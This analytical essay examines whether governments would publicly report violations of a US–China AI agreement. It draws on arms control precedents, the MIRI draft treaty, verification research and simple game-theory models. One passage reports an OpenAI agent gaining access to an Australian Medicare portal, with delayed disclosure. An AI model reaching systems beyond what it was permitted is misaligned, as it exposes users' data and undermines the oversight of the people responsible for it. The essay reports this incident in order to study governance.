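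Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had said what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes that understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it, and they still have to decide which military decisions it covers.

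Breaking any of these promises would be a breach of trust but not a legal violation, and it would be easy to overlook. An understanding that one treasury secretary described on television is even weaker than the unilateral American statement on heavy missiles in 1972. The incident channel is meant for accidents, and it will carry only what each government chooses to report about its own laboratories or is willing to ask about the other's.

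### What governments learn from their own companies

In the arms control cases, the accused government generally controlled the weapons programme. Private companies build most frontier AI, so a government may not know that something has gone wrong in its own country. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, argue that this problem comes before any question of trust between Washington and Beijing, because the companies do not currently provide the information that a channel between the two governments would need.

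No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled in Congress. Lee and Hedlin add that the main federal office for testing AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government has much more power over its companies and has recently required safety tests and protections against loss of control. But it divides supervision among several ministries and agencies and has no central body that specialises in AI safety.

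The Trump administration has relied on a voluntary accord instead of new law. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Each company promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on its models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to the text quoted in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) by The Western Journal, a partisan outlet. The government does not appoint the auditor, and the accord prescribes no single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

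At a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company will also "aim to have" its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to "review its compliance with the Accord". The company's own directors will therefore be the first to judge its compliance. They may be independent of its managers, but they have a duty to its shareholders and good reason to avoid a scandal. The auditors report to the same committee. Lee and Hedlin note that the accord does not require the companies to tell regulators about a problem or set a deadline for doing so.

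OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government that one of the company's agents, an AI system that carries out tasks on computers by itself, had gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No treaty covered the incident, and the delay does not prove that OpenAI meant to hide it, since a company may need time to work out what its system did. Governments have given the same reason for their own delays. But Australia depended on a foreign company to tell it what had happened on its own system. If a treaty had forbidden such access, the US government might also have learned of the breach late, and then had to decide whether to embarrass one of its leading companies.

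### A treaty run by the two leading powers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to halt the race to more powerful AI, has published one of the most detailed draft treaties. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until people know how to do so safely, which might take decades. They acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a similar worldwide moratorium and noted that few people had tried to write concrete terms.

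The MIRI draft limits training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Countries must place any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, in buildings they have declared to the coalition. The draft also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.

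Some of these rules would be much easier to judge than others, and most have a counterpart in the arms control disputes:

| Rule in the MIRI draft | What a government would need to show | Closest earlier dispute |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | How much calculation a particular run used | The 9M729, where the limit was clear but the missile's range was hard to prove |
| No large group of chips outside a declared building | That the building exists and contains the chips | Krasnoyarsk if the site is huge, the Soviet germ laboratories if it is small |
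| Gather and register all such chips within 120 days | That a country missed the date | The Soviet delay in dismantling 41 old launchers |
| No research towards superintelligence | What the researchers were doing and where it was leading | Germ research that could serve either vaccines or weapons |

A violator could break the compute limit, which looks like the firmest rule, before anyone had finished arguing about the evidence. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so 1,600 would need about a week if they worked together equally efficiently. The Obama administration took more than two years to turn its suspicion about the 9M729 into a public finding. At 2025 prices, 1,600 H100s would cost about $50 million. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000.

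A single illegal training run would probably not be dangerous in itself, because Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level at which they expect AI to become a threat. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much compute as the limit allows. A safety margin makes sense when nobody knows where the danger begins, but it also means that the first proven violation may look minor. Officials who want to keep the agreement could then truthfully say that the violation does not matter much.

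### From evidence to a verdict

Research on detecting violations has advanced faster than agreement on what to do with the results. Harack, Trager and colleagues concluded in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify many possible AI agreements without speculative advances in technology, though some would require heavy investment in new equipment. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues identified six largely independent ways to check compliance. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of these devices do not exist yet. If they work, a government will find it harder to claim that it cannot tell whether a partner is cheating, but someone will still have to accuse the partner.

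Under the MIRI draft, intelligence agencies and police forces would help find the world's existing chips by combining their information with power consumption data, supply chain records and inspections. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring, receive an updated register of each country's chips at least every 90 days, and run protected channels for whistleblowers. Countries could share information and demand "challenge inspections" of places they suspected. But they would still have to protect their sources, as Washington did in the INF dispute, and their intelligence agencies could choose which suspicions to pass on.

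The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, though other powerful states might join later. Scher and colleagues give special weight to the checks these two countries carry out themselves, writing that parties "must have the means to verify compliance to their satisfaction". In practice, each government would decide for itself whether the other was complying, much as under the SALT agreements.

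A collective verdict against either leading country would be hard to get. The draft requires the council's consensus for at least one sensitive decision, whether a country may buy chip-making equipment, which depends partly on the risk that the buyer will leave the agreement. If findings of noncompliance also needed consensus, the accused could block them, as the Soviet Union could have blocked any Security Council inquiry into its germ weapons. And if Washington and Beijing each knew of a violation by the other but both preferred to say nothing, as the American and Soviet governments did about their air battles over Korea, the smaller members might never hear of the violations.

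The technical body could also settle a dispute by changing the rule. Scher and colleagues would let it revise the definition of a large group of chips, and they expect the compute limits to change as methods improve. The coalition would need this flexibility because the compute needed for a given level of capability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. But the body could also use it to avoid an accusation, by deciding that a suspicious site had never met the definition, much as the START commission accommodated Russia's RS-24 missile.

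Governments are as likely to accuse a partner wrongly as to play down a real violation. Scher and colleagues write that the "PRC will assume the U.S. is hiding chips", and they expect Americans to assume the same about China. This mutual suspicion is a good argument for compulsory inspections, which can show that a country is complying as well as that it is cheating. It also suggests that officials would read ambiguous evidence as a sign of cheating.

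### What would follow a finding

The draft describes enforcement in escalating steps. Countries would start with "standard tools of international pressure such as diplomacy and economic sanctions". If these failed, they could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the development of superintelligence. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a version published on If Anyone Builds It, a website for a book by MIRI researchers, calls the drastic measures "Protective Actions" and places them in Article XII. Article XI sets out a process for resolving disputes, so that countries take such actions only when they have to.

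Scher and colleagues mention one possible use of Article XII, disabling a country's AI chips if it "persists in violating the agreement". The draft prepares for this by gathering chips into a limited number of known buildings, ideally within 12 hours of an international airport, where they are easier to inspect and, if necessary, shut down. Disabling the chips is a physical answer to Iklé's question about what happens after detection. A country has less to gain from cheating if it knows others can quickly disable its chips.

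The outline of the agreement, however, leaves the choice to governments. Members "can" use the agreed measures and "could" escalate, but no particular finding triggers a particular penalty. This discretion is sensible, because an automatic response could mean attacking a data centre after a mistaken reading, and automatic penalties can push officials to fudge the finding, as American presidents did with Pakistan. But if every response is optional, nothing happens unless the government that finds the evidence wants to act. For a nuclear power, "disabling" another nuclear power's chips without its consent could mean war.

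Much of the draft's discussion of force seems to concern countries other than the agreement's two leaders. It says that its efforts to stop the spread of AI chips focus mainly on states outside the agreement. Abecassis, one of its authors, has compared the agreement to a defensive military coalition, citing former enemies who united against an urgent common threat. The comparison works well when a small country tries to build superintelligence in defiance of everyone else, but it is less helpful when one of the two leaders cheats, because the coalition cannot survive without that leader. The draft recognizes part of this difficulty, saying that leaders may have to weigh the danger of a secret project against "the risk of nullifying the agreement and building ASI themselves". A president who thought that risk was greater might keep quiet about the secret project.

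In MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal guide to the draft's 15 articles, Scher and colleagues suggest a possible path to adoption that starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adds restrictions in stages. The US–China dialogue might count as an early step, though neither government has said it wants to adopt the agreement.

Other writers would do without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, argued that the great powers already deter one another. They expected that if one power tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with covert cyberattacks and, in the extreme case, striking its data centres. They called this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each state would decide alone,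 without an agreed rule, whether a rival's project had gone too far.

A government that says nothing publicly may still respond forcefully, for example by secretly sabotaging a rival's training run. Secrecy might reduce the pressure to retaliate, as in the Korean air war. It would also keep the public and allies from learning that the rival had alarmed the government and what the government had risked in response.

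### Sanctions that did not come

Economic sanctions are near the bottom of the MIRI ladder, but governments can see even those as too damaging to their own interests. In December 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the Trump administration had shelved plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over Salt Typhoon, a vast hacking campaign that had broken into American telephone companies. It said officials feared that sanctions would upset the trade truce Trump and Xi had reached that autumn. The report relied on unnamed officials, so the motive is not certain.

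The campaign did not violate a treaty, since states do not generally ban spying by agreement. The evidence was not secret, since the United States had already publicly accused China and, in January 2025, had sanctioned a Chinese company over the hacking. The administration reportedly held back the next penalty, which would have targeted the ministry itself. If so, it valued the truce more than the punishment, which is enough to explain its restraint without any doubts about the intelligence.

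The truce is still part of the background to the AI talks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two governments have extended it to 10 January 2027. Bessent helped negotiate the original truce, his department administers sanctions, and he has spoken for the administration on the AI dialogue. An official in that position would find it hard to consider a Chinese breach of an AI agreement without thinking about trade. If he played down a breach, personal sympathy for Beijing would be an unlikely reason, because KJZZ describes him as more hawkish on China than the commerce secretary.

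Washington has accepted some quarrels despite the truce. TechRadar reports that the Commerce Department recently restricted Chinese firms' access to advanced chips through data centres abroad, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead anyway. The administration may treat chip controls differently because they directly protect an American advantage, whereas sanctions on a spy agency mostly express disapproval. A penalty for breaking an AI agreement could be of either kind. A government that feared losing its lead would have its own reasons to cut off chips, since doing so would slow the violator down.

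## Features of AI competition that would encourage or discourage silence

A government that caught a partner breaking an AI agreement would face many of the pressures that muted earlier responses, though some would be stronger and others weaker. AI systems improve quickly, the chips that train them have many lawful uses, and anyone who holds a finished model can copy it. But large data centres are hard to hide, and some of the people working in them may fear what they are building. The government's response would also depend heavily on how much inspection the agreement allowed, because with little access it would have to rely on secret intelligence that it could not easily show to others.

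### Why states limit what inspectors can see

States spend enormous sums on arms races that an agreement could in principle spare them, yet they seldom reach one. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the usual explanation, fear of cheating, is incomplete because a state can prove that it is complying by letting the other side inspect. But inspectors checking that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring does both, the states will not make a deal.

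In their model, a state that cheats has a chance λ (lambda) of finishing its new weapon in each period. If it does not finish, the other side has a chance τ (tau) of catching it. Either event ends the agreement. Leaving out the lower value that states put on future gains, the state will comply if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k.

Here S is the most the other side can offer as a reward for complying, G is how much better off the cheater would be getting the weapon than being punished, and k is the cost of trying to build the weapon. Suppose S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1.

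| Chance of finishing the weapon in each period | Lowest chance of detection that deters cheating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 30% | 71% |

If inspections that catch more than half of all attempts to cheat would expose a state's military secrets, an agreement would be possible in the first two rows but not in the last. The faster a state can cheat, the closer the monitoring has to be, and the more likely the state is to refuse it.

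Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so because it feared the United States would use the findings to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. American analysts took the obstruction and the lack of evidence as signs that Iraq was hiding the programmes skilfully. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers limited their largest warships, which spies could monitor without inspections, but failed to limit their armies or air forces.

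Coe and Vaynman tried to explain why agreements are rare, not why governments keep quiet about violations. But states that reach an agreement despite a severe trade-off between transparency and security will probably settle for weak inspections and rely on their own spies and satellites. They may then have strong evidence of cheating that they cannot show to anyone, as the United States did with Russia's cruise missile.

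The trade-off between verification and secrecy could be severe for AI. In *Proving the Negative*, an article for the website War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare training runs above a certain size. An inspector checking a run might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they are running. Those facts could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites do military work. Better AI would let inspectors learn more from the data they collect, including data stored for years.

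Daley fears that these problems would make one another worse. A state that worries about spying restricts inspections, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more inspections, which increases the worry about spying. A similar dispute held up a complete nuclear test ban in early 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests.

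Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about an agreement that covers only superintelligence. They think states could identify the largest training sites without entering them, and could keep military computing out of those buildings so that inspections would expose fewer secrets. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also recommend separate buildings. Separate buildings would help, but governments would have to require them before the sites were built, and Daley points out that one cluster of chips may serve researchers, ordinary customers and intelligence agencies.

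### Speed, doubt and secret sources

An AI treaty violation can happen quickly, which makes it harder for other governments to respond in time. The Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk took years to build, so Washington could discover it, consult its lawyers and make an accusation long before anyone switched it on. A training run might last only weeks. By the time officials had checked their evidence and agreed on what to say, the run could be over, and they might see little point in starting a quarrel about it. But if they thought a warning could still stop the run, the shortage of time would be a reason to make the accusation at once. Short training runs are therefore most likely to lead to silence when a government needs a long review before it can accuse anyone.

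Ambiguous evidence gives officials a respectable reason to wait. A building full of AI chips may be training a forbidden model or running customer service for an online shop. Daley places large computing sites somewhere between missile silos, which have no civilian use, and biotechnology plants, which can make beer, vaccines or weapons. He also notes that developers can make a model more capable without another training run, by having it do more computing when it answers a question. Officials could then say, correctly, that the developers of an alarming new system had broken no rule.

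The wording of the agreement could remove some of this doubt. If states have to declare every large site, an accuser needs to show only that an undeclared one exists, whatever its owner does there. The ABM Treaty, by contrast, allowed space-tracking radars anywhere, so the Soviet Union could defend its radar at Krasnoyarsk by claiming that it was for tracking objects in space. Ambiguity does not always lead to silence, though. In the 1980s American officials repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of treaty violations based on uncertain readings of its nuclear tests.

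A government might learn of a forbidden training run by breaking into the developer's computer network. If it published what it found, the developer could work out how the spies got in and shut them out. The government would lose this access just when it most wanted to know what the model could do. It would also have to admit that it had hacked a foreign company.

Officials could avoid some of this by using the secret intelligence to decide where to look, then publishing only evidence that others can check. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues list evidence that could expose a hidden data centre, including satellite and infrared images, suppliers' records, news reports and inspections of suspicious buildings. This would work less well if the forbidden run took place at a site the violator had already declared. Outsiders would see the same building and much the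 same activity, so the stolen records might be the only proof.

### Rivals, copies and countercharges

A government may also fear that exposing one violation will lead other states to start their own training runs. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a "trust dilemma", in which each state prefers to hold back if the others do, but to race if they do not. In their illustration, two states get 10 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

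With these numbers, a state should hold back as long as it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other is also holding back. It could therefore hold back even if it strongly suspected the other of racing, but not if it had proof. This would give an accuser who wanted to prevent a race a reason to leave the matter unclear, much as Henry Kissinger hoped to do with Israel's bomb.

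The result depends on how dangerous the states think superintelligence is. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, a state would hold back only if it were more than 50 per cent confident that its rival would too. If racing alone were worth more than 10, each state would race whatever the other did, and the agreement would not last. Katzke and Futerman assume that leaders understand the dangers and act rationally, which may make cooperation look easier than it is.

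Fear that other states will imitate a violation is probably a weaker reason for silence with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Washington worried that Egypt, India, Japan and Sweden might react to an Israeli bomb. Katzke and Futerman expect that only a few rich states with their own AI companies, data centres or chip factories could build superintelligence, and they focus on the United States and China. If either caught the other cheating, the state most likely to react would already know. It might still want to keep the news from its own companies, which would ask why they had to obey a limit that their competitors were ignoring.

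A violation is harder to undo when it produces an AI model that can be copied. The Soviet Union could dismantle a radar while American satellites watched, but a trained AI model is a set of files, and deleting one copy does not prove that no others exist. Daley writes that detecting a forbidden training run only after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". In the model of hidden violations, governments are most tempted to conceal breaches that nobody can reverse.

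Knowing about the AI model would still be useful. Running it for many users or training a more powerful successor takes a lot of chips, and other states could try to restrict the supply. They could also strengthen their defences against the model. The theoretical model of hidden violations leaves out these benefits because it measures only how many states comply.

An accuser also has to consider its own record. The Soviet Union answered American complaints about Krasnoyarsk and Soviet germ laboratories with countercharges and demands. A government that accused a rival of an illegal training run could expect a similar response, and it might not know what its own companies had been doing. Cautious officials would want to find out first, and they might stay silent if they found violations at home.

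However, past countercharges did not stop Washington from pressing its case over Krasnoyarsk for six years. Complaints on both sides can even make a settlement easier, because each government can correct something without looking like the only offender. In the 1970s the United States shrank the shelters over its missile silos, and the Soviet Union took down a net that hid one of its own. A government that trusted its companies could also invite inspectors in and challenge its rival to do the same.

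### Money at stake

The US government has a direct financial interest in selling AI chips to China, its main rival. In December 2025 President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to China if the government received 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025). VOA reported in late November 2026 that Washington was still allowing some of these sales under licence. If Washington cut off the chips to punish China for breaking an AI agreement, it would lose its share of the proceeds and hurt Nvidia, an American company.

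Wider trade interests matter more. When the administration reportedly shelved its sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacking campaign, it was protecting a trade truce with China. Under the truce, the United States agreed not to impose 100 per cent tariffs on Chinese goods, and China held off on restricting exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, as Malay Mail's *Washington pauses punishing Chinese hackers on rare earths deal* (2025) explains. Just Security's *America's Cyber Retreat Is Undermining Indo-Pacific Security* argued that the decision sent the wrong message to Beijing and to allies that Chinese hackers were also targeting.

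Hacking does not break an AI treaty, so the comparison is imperfect. Matt Pearl, a security expert quoted by Axios, said that earlier administrations had also softened their stance on China during trade talks, and that the government could still indict hackers or attack their systems. The United States also kept its ban on selling China the most advanced chips. And a Chinese breach of an AI agreement could threaten American companies' lead, so those companies might lobby for punishment as hard as chip makers lobbied against it.

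### Pressures to speak

Leaders who thought a forbidden model could threaten their country's survival would find it harder to ignore one. They might also accept more intrusive inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) judged that states were less willing to accept the burdens of verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because AI was a lower priority, but that this could change as the risks became more pressing. A frightened government may still keep quiet if it fears the consequences of an accusation more. Not all leaders see the danger. At the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that it needed watching.

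Public hostility to AI would make a muted response riskier at home. VOA reports that Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Legislators who shared her view would probably want to know about any violation, but so would opponents of the agreement, who could use one to argue that limits do not work. Senator Henry Jackson's hearings on Soviet compliance had a similar double effect in the 1970s.

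Whistleblowers could fill some gaps in monitoring. Scher and Thiergart point out that whistleblowing and interviews need no new technology, so they would be especially important if states wanted an agreement soon. Scher and colleagues add that people working on a secret project may themselves fear superintelligence. Vladimir Pasechnik left the Soviet germ weapons programme partly out of disgust with the work. But he told the British government, which shared his account with Washington and kept it from the public for years. A whistleblower who tells only one government adds to what that government knows but doesn't make it more likely to speak publicly.

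Large data centres are easier for everyone to see because they need a great deal of power and construction work. Katzke and Futerman think a project to build superintelligence would be very hard to keep secret. A government gains little by keeping quiet about a building that journalists can find in commercial satellite photographs. But the photographs don't show what the chips inside are doing, and Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that monitoring would become harder if better methods allowed developers to train advanced models at smaller sites.

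Independent evaluators might notice that a model was much more capable than its declared training could explain. METR, one of the best-known evaluators, measures how difficult a task AI systems can complete. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity. Each evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. A violator would also have no reason to submit a secret model for testing. Evaluators are therefore more likely to tell a government about its own companies than about a hidden project abroad, although knowing about its own companies would at least help the government prepare for countercharges.

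A government may not respond publicly even when a private company discloses evidence. Anthropic found evidence that China had used the company's AI model to carry out 80 to 90 per cent of a cyber espionage campaign. In December 2025, Axios noted that the Trump administration had not publicly responded.

### An undeclared training run

Suppose states A, B and E have agreed to declare every training run above a certain size and to let monitors watch it. A secret source tells E that A has started an undeclared run above that size. B does not know about the run.

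With the numbers from the example about Israel's bomb (10 points for each complying state, minus 1 for secrecy), E gets 9 if it hides the violation, 20 if it publishes and A stops, and 0 if it publishes and A carries on, because B then starts its own run. As before, E should publish if it thinks A is more than 45 per cent likely to stop.

That chance will probably fall as the run goes on. Early on, A has little to lose by stopping, and E might put the chance at 60 per cent. Publishing is then worth 12 points on average, which is better than silence. Once A has finished the model and made copies, the chance might be only 20 per cent. Publishing is then worth 4 points, so silence is better. If a government takes too long to decide, silence may become the better choice even though its evidence is no weaker.

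E could also start by privately demanding that A stop. If A agrees, E gets 19 points, which is the value of both states complying minus what E loses by keeping the matter secret. If A stalls until the model is finished, E will by then prefer to say nothing, which is worth 9. Publishing at the start of the run is worth 12, so E should try a private demand first if it has more than a 30 per cent chance of working.

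But A can make the same calculation. If it expects E to stay silent once the model exists, it has a strong reason to drag out the talks. David Kelly thought that months of negotiation over the visits to Soviet laboratories gave their directors time to clean up. E's demand would be more convincing if E set a date for publishing its evidence, especially if it had already given that evidence to someone who would publish it anyway.

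B may also discover the run without E's help. If it does, B starts its own run, and E ends up with −1 point, having paid for a secret that did not last. The more likely this is, the less E gains by hiding what it knows:

| Chance that B finds out anyway | Average value of hiding | E should publish if the chance that A will stop is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 45% |
| 25% | 6.5 | 33% |
| 50% | 4 | 20% |
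| 75% | 1.5 | 8% |

Whistleblowers and satellite photographs can therefore influence E without proving anything, as long as they make E doubt that the secret will last.

The model leaves out some of E's likely motives. E might care more about what A's AI system can do than about whether B follows A's example. E might also want to train a larger system itself, and A's violation would give it an excuse to leave the agreement. E would then have a reason to publish the evidence even if it had no hope of stopping A.

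### The cost of a delay

Britain and the United States delivered their joint protest about seven months after Pasechnik defected, and their experts first visited the laboratories about eight months after that. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has been doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 3.4 in the seven months between defection and protest, and by a factor of about 13 in the fifteen months between defection and the first visit.

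The result depends heavily on the doubling time:

| Delay | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | If it takes 7 months, the earlier trend | If it takes 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months, from the defection to the protest | 3.4-fold | 2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 15 months, from the defection to the first visits | 13-fold | 4.4-fold | 3.7-fold |

Anthropic sells AI models, so it has an interest in how fast people think the models are improving. But the British government's AI Security Institute found a similar rate for computer security tasks. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of the tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Two later models did substantially better than that trend predicted, though the institute could not say whether a faster trend had begun.

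These figures measure the length of tasks, not danger. METR defines a model's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Most of the tasks involve software. In a note published by METR (2026), one of the measure's designers warned that doubling the time horizon does not double how much work AI can take over. A 13-fold increase would certainly not make a model 13 times as dangerous. It might make no difference to some threats and make others possible for the first time.

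The measurements are also rough. METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a margin of error from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) later found that other reasonable ways of fitting the curve could cut its estimates for recent models by up to 35 per cent. That would matter less for the rate of growth if the error were similar across models.

A treaty that restricted computing power could slow the growth of AI time horizons. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, developed a model in which the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of the computing power that developers use for research and training. If computing power grows half as fast, a doubling time of four months becomes eight, as in the last column of the table. Their model assumes that AI cannot keep speeding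 up its own development without more computing power. They tested one of the model's predictions on two families of AI models and did not consider the results decisive.

However, a treaty slows only the states that obey it, so a violator could pull further ahead each month the others waited. A delay might therefore matter more under a treaty than without one. But a secret project might have fewer chips and progress more slowly than an open one. The Soviet comparison may also exaggerate the harm from waiting, because Pasechnik's debriefing took up several of the seven months, and any government would need some time to check a new source.

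### Checks that would change the choice

A government would be most encouraged to speak up if it caught a training run before it finished, because the violator could still stop. Daley recommends monitoring throughout training and a quick procedure for challenging a suspicious run. He also wants states to agree in advance on a range of penalties, starting with measures such as extra inspections. Mild initial penalties would make it easier for a government to report its findings honestly. American presidents kept certifying that Pakistan had no bomb partly because the only alternative was to cut off its aid.

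States would accept closer monitoring more readily if it exposed less information unrelated to compliance. Daley proposes that inspection systems separate the evidence of compliance from other secrets and let the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of unrelated information in a few limited tests, but he admits that nobody knows whether this approach would work against a determined government.

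States could also settle some technical doubts before anyone had a reason to exploit them. Daley suggests joint tests of what each monitoring method can detect, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives warning. If A and E had already agreed on what a method could detect, E's officials would find it harder to dismiss an awkward result as unreliable. Scientists did similar work for two decades before the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but an AI agreement would need answers much sooner.

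Sending reports to more than one recipient would make it harder for any government to suppress them. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body in their draft treaty to rely mainly on member governments for key intelligence, so a government could keep an inconvenient report to itself. Whistleblowers who could go directly to the technical body would weaken governments' control over what it learns. But intelligence agencies might then share less if they thought their secrets would leak.

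Exposing a violation can do harm if it happens too late. Suppose a whistleblower reveals A's run only after A has finished the model and copied it. E can no longer keep the secret, A has little reason to back down, and B has proof that A cheated. The disclosure may then start the race that E was trying to prevent, whereas the same report a few weeks earlier might have stopped the run.
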